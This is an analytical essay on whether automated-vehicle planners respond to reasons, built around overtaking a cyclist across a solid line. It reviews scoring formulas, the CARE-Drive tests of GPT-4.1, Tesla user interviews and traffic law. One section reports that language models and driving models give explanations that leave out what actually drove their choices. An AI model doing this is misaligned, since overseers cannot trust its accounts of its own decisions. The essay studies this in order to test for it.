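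Another rule would pick the candidate whose worst-off stakeholder scores highest. The candidates' lowest scores in the table are 0.925, 0.930, 0.923 and 0.272, so this rule also selects the 2-metre pass, but by a margin of only 0.005. With an 8-metre comfort distance, the rule would still give the cyclist little protection.

### What the balance function does

For three stakeholders and an ideal of equal weights, the printed balance function is

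*B* = (1 − *D*/*N*) × *M*

*D* is the root-mean-square difference between the actual weights and the ideal ones. *N* is the square root of the sum of the squared ideal weights, which is 0.577 for three weights of one third. *M* is the smallest ratio of any actual weight to its ideal. With equal weights, *D* is 0 and *M* is 1, so *B* is 1.

Suryana and colleagues give the example of weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, for which they report a balance of 0.487. The printed formula gives a different answer. *D* is 0.189 and *M* is 0.2 divided by one third, or 0.6, so

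*B* = (1 − 0.189/0.577) × 0.6 = 0.404

Without the division by *N*, the formula gives (1 − 0.189) × 0.6 = 0.487. The software probably used this simpler formula, but the thesis still contains the printed formula and the value that doesn't match it.

The mistake doesn't change which trajectory ranks first. The balance function *B* depends only on the weights, which are the same for all the candidates in a comparison, so multiplying every total by 0.404 or by 0.487 leaves their order unchanged.

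The function therefore doesn't prevent a stakeholder from being neglected. Suppose an engineer gives the cyclist a weight of 0.01 and splits the rest equally between the policymaker and the driver. *B* falls to about 0.02, so every total becomes very small, but the planner still chooses the candidate it would have chosen without the function. If the engineer lowers the cyclist's weight to zero, *B* is zero and all the candidates tie at zero. Suryana and colleagues observe that when one stakeholder has no weight, the scores converge and no clear preference emerges. This happens because every score is multiplied by zero, and the policymaker and the driver may still clearly prefer one candidate.

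Their map also shows higher totals near the centre, where the weights are almost equal. The balance function alone would tend to produce this pattern, so the pattern isn't evidence that balanced weights lead to better driving.

Suryana and colleagues suggest that designers who want strict compliance with the law may have to update the balance function as well as the weights, since changing the weights alone may not change the decision. The need to update the balance function doesn't follow from the formula, because a different ideal distribution would change the size of the totals but not their order, as long as *B* stayed above zero. The change could matter if the planner compared the total with a fixed threshold. With *B* at 0.404, for instance, no trajectory could reach 0.7. Engineers can also use the function to detect lopsided weights, but they could do that before the vehicle left the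 factory.

To discourage manoeuvres that neglect someone on the road, the function would have to depend on the stakeholders' scores for each trajectory instead of their weights. It could reduce a candidate's total when one person's score is much lower than the others'. Staying 7 metres behind the cyclist would then receive a large penalty, because it scores 1 for the policymaker and 0.27 for the cyclist.

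### How sensitive is the choice?

Suryana and colleagues conclude that minor changes in the weights can switch the chosen trajectory. In the example above, if the driver has a weight of 0.10, the policymaker 0.16 and the cyclist 0.74, the planner passes with a 1-metre gap. If 0.01 is moved from the policymaker to the cyclist, the planner chooses the 3-metre gap instead, by a margin of less than 0.0001.

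Such switching points are unavoidable, as with the cost function, but most weights are not near a switching point. In the example, the large gap scores higher than the small one only if the cyclist has about five times the policymaker's weight, so an engineer starting from equal weights would have to make a big change. Staying behind requires an even more extreme weighting: if the cyclist and the driver share the remaining weight equally, the policymaker needs more than 97% of the total before the vehicle obeys the line.

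The policymaker needs so much weight because crossing the line barely lowers the policymaker's score. Four seconds on the wrong side during the 1-metre pass reduce the average by only 0.017. Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that treating compliance as a matter of degree is a limitation, since a police officer, for example, may think that a vehicle either crossed the line or did not.

Suppose the policymaker's score is 0 for any plan that crosses the line and 1 for any that does not. With equal weights, the 3-metre pass now scores highest, at 0.646 against 0.642 for the 1-metre pass, because once the vehicle is breaking the law, staying near the line no longer raises the policymaker's score. Staying behind scores highest once the policymaker has more than about 37% of the weight, compared with 97% under the earlier scoring function. The choice of scoring function can therefore matter more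 than a large change in the weights, but the published sensitivity analysis varied only the weights.

Each person's influence also depends on how much their score varies, not only on their weight. The cyclist's score differs by just 0.012 across the three passes, so a weight of one third gives the cyclist very little influence on that comparison. Cornelisse, in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, criticises the weights in another driving score as arbitrary. That score, from a benchmark called WOSAC, combines nine measures of simulated driving, and collisions and leaving the road account for half of it.

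In the example, the 1-metre pass wins under a wide range of weights, including equal ones, so a regulator who saw a vehicle make it would learn little about the designer's priorities. This limits one of the benefits that Suryana and colleagues claim. They suggest that an observer could work backwards from a vehicle's choice to the weights that might have produced it, and that regulators could use the framework to check planned behaviour without access to the manufacturer's code. Observing choices in many different situations would narrow the range of possible weights, but only if the regulator already knew the scoring functions.

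### Counting one delay several times

Some of the 13 kinds of reason from the interview study overlap. Getting stuck behind a cyclist makes the trip less efficient, annoys the passenger and may reduce people's acceptance of automated driving. An engineer could score these separately as efficiency, comfort and acceptance, but the same delay would lower all three scores.

The framework limits the damage because the weights of each stakeholder's reasons add up to 1. Suppose the driver has two reasons, a short trip and a safe one, each with a weight of one half. If the engineer replaces the short trip with efficiency, comfort and acceptance and weights the four reasons equally, delay accounts for three quarters of the driver's score and safety for one quarter. The driver's total weight is unchanged, but the share given to safety has halved.

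The number of stakeholders has no similar limit. If the engineer adds the drivers behind as one group and keeps the weights equal, the cyclist's share falls from one third to one quarter. If ten drivers are waiting and each counts separately, it falls to one thirteenth. Ten delayed people seem to matter more than one, so some change is reasonable. But the engineer would be making a major decision about the cyclist's safety just by choosing how to group the people in the queue.

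One cause can lower two scores without being double counted. Suryana notes that following closely for a long time lowers both the cyclist's and the driver's score, and both should count because it bothers the two people in different ways. To detect double counting, an engineer could ask whether each loss would remain if the other disappeared. A passenger with plenty of time may still dislike crawling along behind a bicycle, so some of the discomfort is separate from the delay, and the rest should be counted in only one of the scores.

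The policymaker's score has a less obvious overlap, because the purpose of the line is safety. If the planner scores the risk to the cyclist and to oncoming drivers directly, and also scores staying within the line, it counts some of the safety benefit twice. When the other lane is certainly empty, it penalises crossing the line for a danger that doesn't exist. The line may still matter for other reasons, such as predictability and respect for the law, but an engineer would have to decide how much of the score should represent them.

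### Comparing one person's score with another's

Adding scores assumes that a given score means the same thing for everyone. With the monitor's settings, a score of 0.5 means 13.5 seconds close behind the cyclist for the driver, a car 4.5 metres away for the cyclist, and a car 3.5 metres over the centre line for the policymaker. With equal weights, the framework treats these as equally bad. The studies cited by Suryana and colleagues support the idea that drivers grow impatient and cyclists become uneasy, but not that 13.5 seconds behind a cyclist is as bad for the driver as a car 4.5 metres away is for the cyclist.

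The scale of each score acts as an extra weight that the stated weights don't show. If an engineer halved the constant of 0.2 in the driver's formula, the driver's average score during 30 seconds of following would rise from 0.50 to 0.62, although the driver was just as impatient as before. Two manufacturers could therefore announce identical weights and still build vehicles that treat cyclists very differently.

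One response is to ask people to compare whole situations instead of rating their own experience. ScenicRules' *Evaluation against Human Preferences* describes the Reasonable Crowd dataset, in which participants voted on which of two trajectories was safer or more reasonable. An engineer could adjust the constants until the totals ranked trajectories roughly as the voters did. If most people preferred the 2-metre pass to the 1-metre one, the scores in the table would be wrong. But the adjusted scores would reflect the voters' view of a fair compromise, and if most voters drive, they might undervalue cyclists' interests.

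The policymaker raises a different difficulty. A manoeuvre can leave the cyclist or the driver worse off, but a policymaker who wants people not to cross a line isn't harmed when a car crosses it on an empty road. The objection of the expert who refused to rank the stakeholders applies more strongly to a formula in which a passenger's impatience can outweigh the law.

### Weights that change with the situation

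The experts' priorities depended on circumstances such as local law, the level of automation and the traffic. Suryana and colleagues started with equal weights but accept that real situations often require unequal ones. They leave open which weights are ethically appropriate and whether these should change during a trip.

Some changes that seem to call for a different weight should be made in the scores instead. If a passenger needs a hospital, ten minutes of delay do more harm than on an ordinary trip, so the driver's score should fall faster. The relative weight of harm to the passenger and harm to the cyclist can stay the same. Putting urgency in the score also makes the planner easier to check with the change-one-reason test. At present, the driver's formula has no term for urgency, so the planner can represent an emergency only by changing the driver's weight.

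Changing the weight has side effects. Suppose the planner raises the driver's weight from one third to 0.6 and lowers the other two to 0.2. Every benefit to the driver now counts three times as much as the same benefit to the cyclist, including benefits unrelated to the emergency, such as a smooth ride if that is among the driver's reasons. Under the printed formula, the balance function would also reduce every total to 40% of its previous size, even though the weights were changed to reflect the emergency.

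*Addressing ethical challenges in automated vehicles* (2024) presents a related approach, Augmented Utilitarianism. It proposes an explicit ethical goal function and a method for asking society which moral attributes the function should include, with repeated refinement. This could give the weights a better basis than an engineer's guess, but it doesn't settle who has the authority to approve them.

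Suryana and colleagues also point out that they tested only one vehicle and one cyclist, without dense traffic or long-term planning, and that the formulas may not match how people interpret a vehicle's behaviour. They propose applying the framework to trajectories from other planners. This would be useful, particularly if the planners included one that kept a wide gap and one that followed at a comfortable distance, since the present scores favour a narrow gap in one comparison and endless waiting in the other.

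## How can one test whether a vehicle responds to reasons?

A planner that ranks rules or scores trajectories responds to a reason only if an engineer has written a rule or formula for it. Some newer driving models learn from text as well as images, so they might recognise considerations that no engineer has written a rule or formula for. They can also output reasons for a manoeuvre, but those reasons may not have affected it.

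### From words to a trajectory

Alpamayo-R1, which the chip maker Nvidia presented in late 2025, is one such model. It receives camera images and a record of the vehicle's recent movements. A language model that can also interpret images writes a short explanation naming a decision and its causes, such as slowing down because a cyclist is ahead. A second network uses the images and the explanation to generate the vehicle's acceleration and the curvature of its path over the next few seconds, which together determine the trajectory.

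The explanation may not cause the trajectory, even though it comes first, because the second network also has information from the images and may make little use of the words. For example, the model might write that it is staying behind a cyclist because the line is solid, when it would have stayed behind on any narrow road.

*CARE-Drive* (Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues, 2026) points out that Alpamayo-R1 learned from explanations people wrote after watching recorded drives. These explanations give the driver's apparent reasons for acting, so a model can learn to produce plausible explanations without learning to act on them.

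General language models do give explanations that leave out what influenced their answers. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed models example questions whose right answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A on new questions and gave justifications that didn't mention the pattern.

Nvidia's researchers tried to make Alpamayo-R1's explanations and actions agree. During training, software translated each trajectory into a simple description, such as slowing down in the lane, and rewarded the model if the description matched its explanation. Nvidia reports that agreement rose by 37%. This check can detect a model that writes "wait" and then pulls out, but not one that waits for a different reason from the one in its explanation.

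A stronger test is to alter the explanation and see whether the action changes. Tamera Lanham and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic did this with general language models in 2023, by cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes, and found that the answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others. An engineer could test a driving model by replacing "the line is solid, so wait" with "police have closed the other lane, so pass". If the trajectory stayed the same, the explanation probably had little influence on it.

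Testers can also leave the explanation aside and apply the change-one-reason test to the model's decisions.

### The CARE-Drive experiment

Suryana and colleagues did this with three general-purpose OpenAI models: GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions, mini and nano. Each had to choose between following a cyclist and overtaking across a double solid line; none produced a trajectory. The models received a still image from the driver's viewpoint and a written description of the scene, which included the cyclist's speed (13 kilometres an hour), the distance to the cyclist (10 metres) and whether there was other traffic.

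Every prompt told the model that it was the decision-making part of an automated vehicle. Some prompts also included a policy containing the 13 kinds of reason from the expert interviews. Under this policy, avoiding physical harm always came first, and the model had to weigh the other reasons, including legality, efficiency and comfort, against each other. The researchers also asked the models to answer directly, to think step by step, or to work through the benefits and risks of both options before choosing.

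In the first scene, the opposite lane was empty, nobody was behind the vehicle, and it had been following the cyclist for 24 seconds. The researchers ran each prompt 30 times because these models can give different answers to the same prompt. The table shows how often each model chose to overtake.

| Model | No reasons | Reasons, direct answer | Reasons, step by step | Reasons, both options compared |
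|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 15 | 28 | 25 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0 | 0 | 8 | 11 |

Without the reasons, none of the models overtook, even when the prompt told them to think step by step or compare both options. Suryana and colleagues count overtaking as the correct answer because they say a clear majority of experts recommended it. But only seven of the 18 experts volunteered an opinion, so agreement with this majority is weak evidence of good judgement.

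The researchers say they do not claim a causal relationship between reasons and decisions, although their abstract describes the framework as testing for causal influence. They are more cautious than they need to be about the prompt as a whole. Only the added text differed, so it must have changed the decisions.

It is less clear which part of the text mattered. The researchers always supplied all 13 reasons together, and the policy listed legality among the things to weigh. A model that treats traffic law as binding unless told otherwise might overtake simply because the policy allows it. To find out, the researchers could have left out the reasons and told the model it may break traffic rules, or kept the reasons and ranked legality above efficiency and comfort.

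GPT-4.1's explanations don't show how much the law counted in its decisions either. The researchers checked 360 of its answers, and all of them described crossing the line as illegal, whether the decision was to cross or to stay behind.

### Selecting the prompt that overtakes most

The researchers next tested GPT-4.1 in three scenes, with either a few sentences of explanation or no limit on length. In the second scene, an oncoming vehicle would be 8.5 seconds from a collision while the automated vehicle was passing. The third scene had a vehicle behind but no oncoming traffic. The table gives the share of runs in which the model chose to overtake.

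| Scene | Step by step, no limit | Step by step, few sentences | Both options, no limit | Both options, few sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No other traffic | 50% | 97% | 77% | 97% |
| Oncoming vehicle | 30% | 0% | 93% | 0% |
| Vehicle behind | 17% | 10% | 40% | 3% |

The first and third scenes isolate the effect of one reason, because they use the same image and differ only in the text about the vehicle behind. A driver stuck behind the automated vehicle is a reason to overtake, but the model overtook less often when there was one, in all four columns. With short explanations, it almost stopped overtaking. The model may have treated any extra vehicle as a hazard. Suryana and colleagues do not discuss this reversal.

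An oncoming vehicle is a reason to wait, and in three of the columns the model overtook less often when one was present. When it compared both options at unlimited length, however, it overtook in 28 of 30 runs with an oncoming vehicle, up from 23 without one. That increase could be due to chance, but it does not suggest that the model drove more cautiously.

Suryana and colleagues nevertheless chose the prompt that compared both options for the rest of the experiment, partly because it overtook so often in the scene with the oncoming vehicle. They describe this as agreement with the experts, but the experts had considered a scene with an empty opposite lane. Overtaking may still have been safe, since the researchers cite a study in which drivers passed cyclists with an average of only 3.3 seconds to a collision with oncoming traffic. However, this procedure favours prompts that produce a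 particular answer, whether or not that answer changes when the circumstances do.

### Which reasons changed the decision

In the main experiment, Suryana and colleagues kept the image with the oncoming vehicle and varied the text. They used five times to collision from 1.7 to 8.5 seconds, three following times (12, 18 and 24 seconds), a vehicle behind or none, and a passenger in a hurry or not. They also used two lengths of explanation. They ran each of the 120 combinations (5 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2) 30 times, which gave 3,600 decisions.

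They then fitted a formula for the probability of overtaking, *p*:

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = −1.953 + 3.015*T* + 1.330*B* − 0.872*U* − 0.049*F* − 4.184*L*

Here *T* is the time to collision and *F* the following time, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. *B* is 1 if a vehicle is behind, *U* is 1 if the passenger is in a hurry, and *L* is 1 if the explanation is limited to a few sentences. The ratio *p*/(1 − *p*) is the odds of overtaking. When all five variables are zero, the formula gives a probability of 12.4%. The table shows the effect of changing each variable from 0 to 1 on its own.

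| Change | Direction one would expect | Odds multiplied by | Probability of overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| More time before a collision | Up | 20.4 | 74.3% |
| A vehicle behind | Up | 3.8 | 34.9% |
| A passenger in a hurry | Up, or no change | 0.42 | 5.6% |
| Longer following time | Up | 0.95 (not significant) | 11.9% |
| A shorter explanation | No change | 0.015 | 0.2% |

GPT-4.1 responded in the expected direction to the risk of a collision and to the vehicle behind, but showed no detectable response to the time already spent behind the cyclist. It overtook less when the passenger was in a hurry, which is hard to defend because, even if a passenger's hurry never justifies crossing a solid line, it is hardly a reason to stay behind the cyclist.

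The requested length of the explanation had the largest effect, although it is not a reason for or against overtaking. With the oncoming vehicle at its furthest and another vehicle behind, the formula gives a 92% probability of overtaking. Asking for only a few sentences reduces this to 14%. Suryana and colleagues suggest that a short explanation limits the model's room to reason. That may be right, but tracking also requires a system to ignore irrelevant factors, and the requested length affected this model's decisions more than the distance of the oncoming vehicle did.

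The formula is also only a rough summary. It gives each factor an effect that doesn't depend on the others, but a vehicle behind made overtaking more likely in this experiment and less likely when the opposite lane was empty. It also predicts some overtaking at 1.7 seconds, where the observed rates were close to zero. At the longer following times, overtaking sometimes became less common as the time to collision increased beyond the middle of the range.

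Long explanations are also slow. GPT-4.1 took about 17 to 20 seconds to produce one, and an oncoming car at 50 kilometres an hour covers 230 to 280 metres in that time. So when the researchers connected the model to a simulated vehicle, they used short explanations, which took about four to six seconds. The vehicle overtook when the other lane was empty and stayed behind when a car was coming. This shows that a vehicle can carry out the model's decisions, but the test used only short explanations, and with these the model had almost never chosen to overtake when a car was approaching, however far away it was.

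Suryana and colleagues left out GPT-5.2 and other models because of cost and limited access, so a model newer than GPT-4.1 might do better or worse on the same test.

### Would the model have found the reasons itself?

CARE-Drive tests whether a model uses reasons it is given. A vehicle on the road would have to detect the relevant facts and then recognise that they count for or against a manoeuvre. The experiment supplied most of the facts in words, along with a list of 13 reasons indicating what kinds of thing mattered.

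The main experiment doesn't show that the model used the image, because the image stayed the same while the written time to collision rose from 1.7 to 8.5 seconds. A model that read only the text could have produced the same results.

The prompts without the list of reasons provide a little evidence. They included the empty lane and the 24 seconds spent behind the cyclist, but all the models still stayed behind. The models may have missed the significance of these facts, or recognised it but given the law more weight. The researchers could have distinguished these possibilities by varying the scene without the list. For instance, if a model crossed once police had closed the other lane, it would have recognised a reason that nobody had pointed out. But they included the list throughout the main experiment.

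A harder version of the test would give the reason only in the image. The tester could show a clear road in one image and a blind bend in the next, or add an ambulance to the rear-view camera image, without mentioning either in the text. A model that responds to the text but not to the images can weigh reasons it is given but can't yet find them itself. An engineer could add separate perception software to supply the facts, though someone would again have to decide in advance which facts to look for.

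### What Tesla drivers noticed

People who ride in automated vehicles can report whether the vehicle does what they have reason to want. In *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024) analysed interviews with users of Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta, which could steer, brake and change lanes while the driver supervised. The interviews came from an earlier study of 103 users by Nordhoff and others, and 99 interviews were suitable.

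Because the interviewers had not asked about tracking, the researchers searched the transcripts for words about a driving task, such as "brake", that appeared close to words about safety or trust. They counted the vehicle as tracking the driver's reason if they judged that it had acted as the driver expected. The table totals their results for accelerating, braking, changing lanes and keeping in lane.

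| What the driver felt | Reason tracked | Reason not tracked |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 41 | 13 |
| Unsafe | 0 | 37 |
| Trust | 22 | 2 |
| Lack of trust | 1 | 9 |

Every time drivers described feeling unsafe, the vehicle had failed to act as they expected. Feeling safe was less informative, because the vehicle had also acted unexpectedly in 13 of the 54 cases where drivers felt safe. One driver felt safe because keeping a foot on the accelerator made it easy to override sudden braking, which reflects trust in being able to intervene rather than in the vehicle's response to reasons.

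The method partly guarantees the connection between the driver's feeling of safety and the vehicle's tracking, because the researchers judged both from the same passage. A complaint about frightening braking would usually count as both unsafe and untracked. The researchers recommend adding data from the vehicle, which could show whether it braked for a real hazard that the driver hadn't seen.

In the thesis, Suryana reports a second analysis of the interviews, which also compared drivers' accounts with Tesla's description of four safety features. In more than 80% of the relevant passages, lane departure avoidance and blind spot monitoring worked as Tesla described and the driver viewed them favourably. Accounts of emergency braking and collision warnings were more mixed. Some drivers credited them with preventing a crash, while others said the car braked for nothing or missed debris on the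 road.

A feature could also work as designed and still neglect the driver's reasons. One driver's car stayed in its lane but passed uncomfortably close to parked vehicles. This behaviour would meet the manufacturer's specification but fail a test against the driver's reasons. Neither analysis included the people outside the car, so a driver could be satisfied with a pass that frightened a cyclist.

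### Feeling understood by a steering wheel

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared people's impressions with measurements of their driving. The 24 participants, aged 23 to 36 and mostly students and academics in Delft, used a driving simulator with a virtual-reality headset. The car travelled at a fixed 50 kilometres an hour on a two-way road, and participants controlled only the steering as it overtook slower traffic.

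The experiment compared two ways of sharing the steering. In haptic shared control, the driver and the automation could both turn the wheel at the same time. In traded control, the automation stopped steering once the driver pushed hard enough, and gradually resumed after the driver stopped pushing. Each participant drove once manually and four times in each mode. During every automated drive, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, so the driver had to intervene to avoid a crash.

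After each drive, participants rated several statements from 1 to 10, for example that they had sufficient control, that the vehicle understood their intentions and that they felt responsible. George and colleagues had predicted 15 links between these ratings and behaviour such as reaction time and steering force. The results confirmed one of these links: the more the driver and the automation pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the vehicle understood them.

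Another statistically significant link was unexpected. Drivers felt more in control in the drives where they reacted later to the failure, although a late reaction leaves less time to prevent a crash. If the 15 tests were independent and no real links existed, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% threshold would be about one in two. A strict correction lowers the threshold to 0.05/15, or 0.0033. The result for opposing forces (*p* = 0.001) still passes, but the one for reaction time (*p* = 0.014) does not.

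The choice of mode had clearer effects. With shared control, drivers reacted sooner, applied a lower maximum force and kept a longer time to collision with the motorcyclist. They also tended to report more control, but felt about equally responsible in both modes.

The automation in this experiment followed a recorded path and could not adapt to anyone's intentions. Drivers still felt better understood when it resisted them less. George and colleagues acknowledge that careful tuning of the steering can create this impression without real responsiveness. So a high rating from the person in the car can't replace a test of whether the vehicle's choices change with the reasons.

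### Can behaviour reveal tracking and tracing?

Suryana's thesis concludes from this experiment that data on driving behaviour can capture aspects of tracking in particular events but can't establish tracing by themselves. The claim about tracking goes further than the results. Only one of the 15 predicted links held up, and it concerned whether drivers felt understood by a system that could not respond to them. Behaviour can reveal tracking only if the tester changes a reason and observes the vehicle's response, which the simulator study did not do.

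The second half is more convincing, mainly because of what tracing requires. Suppose two identical vehicles both cross the line to pass a cyclist. The first vehicle's company has an engineer who understands when it will do this and accepts being accountable for it, and the second vehicle's company has nobody like that. Although the vehicles drive the same way, only the first meets the tracing condition. An investigator would have to look at documents, training and the division of responsibilities to tell them apart. The data provide weaker support. George and colleagues tested only two links between behaviour and felt responsibility and found neither, but a study of 24 people could easily miss a modest effect.

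The Tesla interviews also support this. Drivers were formally responsible at all times, but Suryana found that their readiness to intervene declined during quiet driving and recovered when the situation seemed dangerous. A record of a car driving smoothly in its lane would look the same whether or not the driver was ready to intervene.

### A fair comparison of architectures

None of these studies compares planning architectures. CARE-Drive tested language models of different sizes, the interviews concerned one manufacturer, and the simulator study compared two ways of sharing a steering wheel. Closed-loop benchmarks such as nuPlan run different planners on the same scenes, but they don't change one reason at a time or collect cyclists' opinions.

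A fair comparison would give every planner the same scenes and the same information. If the language model's text input included the fact that the passenger needed a hospital, the ranked rules and the cost function would need to receive that fact too. Each team would get equal time to improve its planner on practice scenes, and the team with fixed rules could write as many exceptions as it liked. Otherwise, the new planner might do better only because it had been tuned more carefully.

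The testers would then make small changes to each scene. Some would be relevant, such as an oncoming car, a queue of drivers behind or a closed opposite lane. Others would be irrelevant, such as the colour of the cyclist's jacket or, for a language model, the length of the explanation. Testing six planners on 20 roads, with the original scene and eight changed versions for each road, would take 6 × 20 × 9 = 1,080 tests. Planners that can give different answers to the same scene would need repeated runs.

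Before seeing any results, a panel would record which way each change should move the planner's choice. Testers would then score each planner on the share of relevant changes it responded to in the right direction and the share of irrelevant changes it responded to at all. In the main CARE-Drive experiment, GPT-4.1 responded correctly to two of four relevant changes and also responded to the only irrelevant one. The testers would also need to strengthen each reason in steps, since a planner may respond to a delay of ten minutes but rightly ignore one of ten seconds.

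Some of the relevant changes should be left out of the practice scenes, because a planner with good exceptions might match the others on every reason its engineers knew about. Testing on the withheld changes would show whether an architecture can handle a reason it was not prepared for, which is the main advantage claimed for planners that weigh reasons.

Testers should measure safety separately, because a planner could respond to every reason and still drive badly. Collisions are too rare to be much use as the only measure. If a planner completes 1,000 simulated manoeuvres without one, testers can conclude with 95% confidence only that its collision rate is below about three in 1,000. They should also record the smallest gap to the cyclist, the shortest time to a collision with oncoming traffic and how often other road users had to brake hard. They should report delay and time spent across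 the line alongside these figures, so that a planner can't look efficient merely by taking more risks.

Finally, people would judge the manoeuvres without knowing which planner had produced them. Passengers could experience each manoeuvre in a simulated car, and cyclists could experience it on a bicycle simulator, with the car approaching from behind. If everyone rated two planners, about 34 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between them. The testers should ask separately whether the manoeuvre felt comfortable and whether it was justified, because a cyclist might dislike a pass and still think the driver behind had waited long enough. They should also report the two groups' answers separately. If passengers gave a close pass 9 out of 10 and cyclists gave it 3, an average of 6 would hide the cyclists' objection.

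## Who may decide that a vehicle breaks a traffic rule?

A planner could pass every test of responsiveness to reasons and still break the law each time it crossed a solid line. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo robotaxi for making an illegal U-turn but had no driver to ticket. Lawmakers have since made progress on who is responsible for such violations, but they have given less attention to whether an automated vehicle may ever break a rule on purpose.

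### The law in late 2026

| Rules | Ground for departing from a traffic rule | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | None in the draft safety principles | The company responsible for the authorised vehicle |
| Germany | The vehicle cannot otherwise continue, and a human supervisor approves | The vehicle's keeper, for damage; the supervisor, for the approval |
| European Union | No general exception | The manufacturer, for safety |
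| United Nations (draft) | None in the official summary | The manufacturer |
| California | Safety, under the deployment rules of 2018 | The manufacturer |

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government may authorise a self-driving vehicle only if it can travel "safely and legally". The Act defines travelling legally as having an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction, so an occasional mistake need not disqualify a vehicle. Planned rule-breaking fits this definition badly, because a vehicle built to cross solid lines under certain conditions would commit an infraction every time those conditions were met.

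Ministers must also have "particular regard" to a statement of safety principles. The draft in the UK Government's *Automated vehicles* (2026) begins with the principle that self-driving vehicles should follow traffic laws and the Highway Code, including road markings and temporary restrictions. It lists no exceptions, but the law's existing exceptions still apply, so a vehicle could cross the line to pass a cyclist travelling below 10 miles an hour. The consultation closed on 9 September, and the statement should go before Parliament in 2027, according to BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association. The regulated company will be responsible for compliance. A person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for how the vehicle drives itself.

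Germany's 2021 law comes closest to specifying who may decide that a vehicle breaks a traffic rule. An autonomous vehicle must obey traffic rules by itself. If it could continue only by breaking one, it must enter a "minimal-risk state", which the text put to the Bundestag describes as stopping in the safest possible place with the hazard lights on. The vehicle then proposes manoeuvres to a human technical supervisor and sends data about the situation, and the supervisor decides whether to approve a manoeuvre. The vehicle must refuse any manoeuvre that would endanger someone. The keeper remains liable for damage and must also insure the supervisor.

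This procedure suits a broken-down truck that blocks the lane. It does not help in the cyclist case, because a vehicle behind a cyclist can continue lawfully, however slowly. German law therefore works like Xiao and colleagues' controller, which relaxes a rule only when no plan satisfies every rule.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* requires a fully automated vehicle to comply with the traffic rules of the country where it operates. It gives "Yield, follow" as an example of a suitable response to a cyclist riding in the lane. It permits evasive steering in an emergency and lets a remote operator confirm a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes while stationary, but it doesn't expressly let the vehicle or the operator override a traffic rule. Member states keep the right to regulate how these vehicles circulate, and the manufacturer stays responsible for the system's safety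 throughout its life.

The EU amended the regulation in March 2026 but left the duty to obey traffic rules unchanged. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) makes unlimited production possible only for vehicles that park themselves. Other fully automated vehicles are still limited to 1,500 registrations per type each year under a small-series scheme.

A UN regulation on automated driving would require manufacturers to demonstrate compliance with traffic rules through simulation, track tests and road trials (UN News, 2026). A UN forum approved the text in June, but it is not yet binding. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified governments that the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months. A parallel set of global rules becomes enforceable in a country only after that country has made its own rules (Bennett Jones,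 *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

California went furthest towards a general exception. Its 2018 deployment rules required manufacturers to certify that their vehicles would comply with traffic law except when necessary to enhance the safety of the occupants or other road users. Swerving across the line to avoid a child would meet that condition, but breaking a rule because a passenger is late would not.

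Since 1 July 2026, a Californian police officer who observes an alleged violation may issue a notice to the manufacturer, under the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026). The department then investigates and decides what the manufacturer must fix, and it may restrict, suspend or revoke the operating permit if the manufacturer cannot make the fixes, according to The Washington Times (2026). The notice carries no fine, according to the car site Wheelfront. For a company with thousands of vehicles, the threat to the permit matters far more than a fine would. A notice may also reveal a design choice that every vehicle in the fleet would repeat.

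### Tesla's rolling stops

The clearest case of designed rule-breaking is a feature that Tesla included in Full Self-Driving Beta from 2020. It let the car roll through some junctions where every driver must stop, at up to 5.6 miles an hour. The driver had to enable the feature, and the car could then roll through only if it was approaching slowly, every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 miles an hour or less, visibility was good enough, and the software detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby.

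In January 2022, after meetings with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American vehicle-safety regulator, Tesla agreed to recall 53,822 cars with a feature that let them enter some junctions without a complete stop. The stated reason was that doing so may increase the risk of a crash, though Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries that the feature had caused. Tesla disabled the feature through a software update.

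Tesla's conditions were a fair attempt to identify the junctions where a full stop serves little purpose. However, a full stop is partly meant to give a driver time to notice someone missed at first glance. A rule that lets the car roll when it has detected nobody removes that second look when the first one has missed someone. An empty opposite lane raises the same problem, because the sensors may have missed an oncoming vehicle.

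The recall shows that a manufacturer does not gain the authority to break a traffic rule by listing conditions for doing so, however careful the list. The regulator acted on crash risk and did not have to decide whether breaking a rule would be acceptable if it made the road safer.

A similar dispute arose in October 2025 over a Tesla driving mode called "Mad Max". Drivers reported that cars in this mode exceeded posted speed limits. The regulator asked Tesla for information and stressed that the person behind the wheel was fully responsible for obeying traffic law. That approach works only while a person supervises the car. It would leave nobody responsible in a driverless taxi, so the British and Californian rules hold the company responsible.

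### Why a vehicle should always comply

Predictability is the most practical argument for strict compliance. A driver coming round a bend on a road with a solid line expects nobody to be overtaking. Drivers can learn a public exception, such as the British one for passing slow cyclists, but not the private exceptions of five manufacturers, which may change with the next software update.

Road authorities also tend to paint these lines where drivers can't see far enough to overtake safely. A dip in the road may hide an oncoming car while the lane beyond it looks clear, so a driver may think the rule is pointless in a place where it protects them. A detailed map might show the dip, but a camera alone might not detect it. The engineer would therefore have to establish that the vehicle's information was better than the road authority's before letting the vehicle cross the line.

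Letting a manufacturer decide also raises a problem of democratic authority. Elected governments make traffic rules, and people who disagree can campaign to change them. The cyclist and the oncoming driver never agreed to a manufacturer's judgement about when a vehicle may break those rules. A human driver who breaks a rule also replaces the legislator's judgement, but only for a moment, and can be held accountable for that one decision. A manufacturer decides months in advance, so it can't use the excuse that it had to react quickly.

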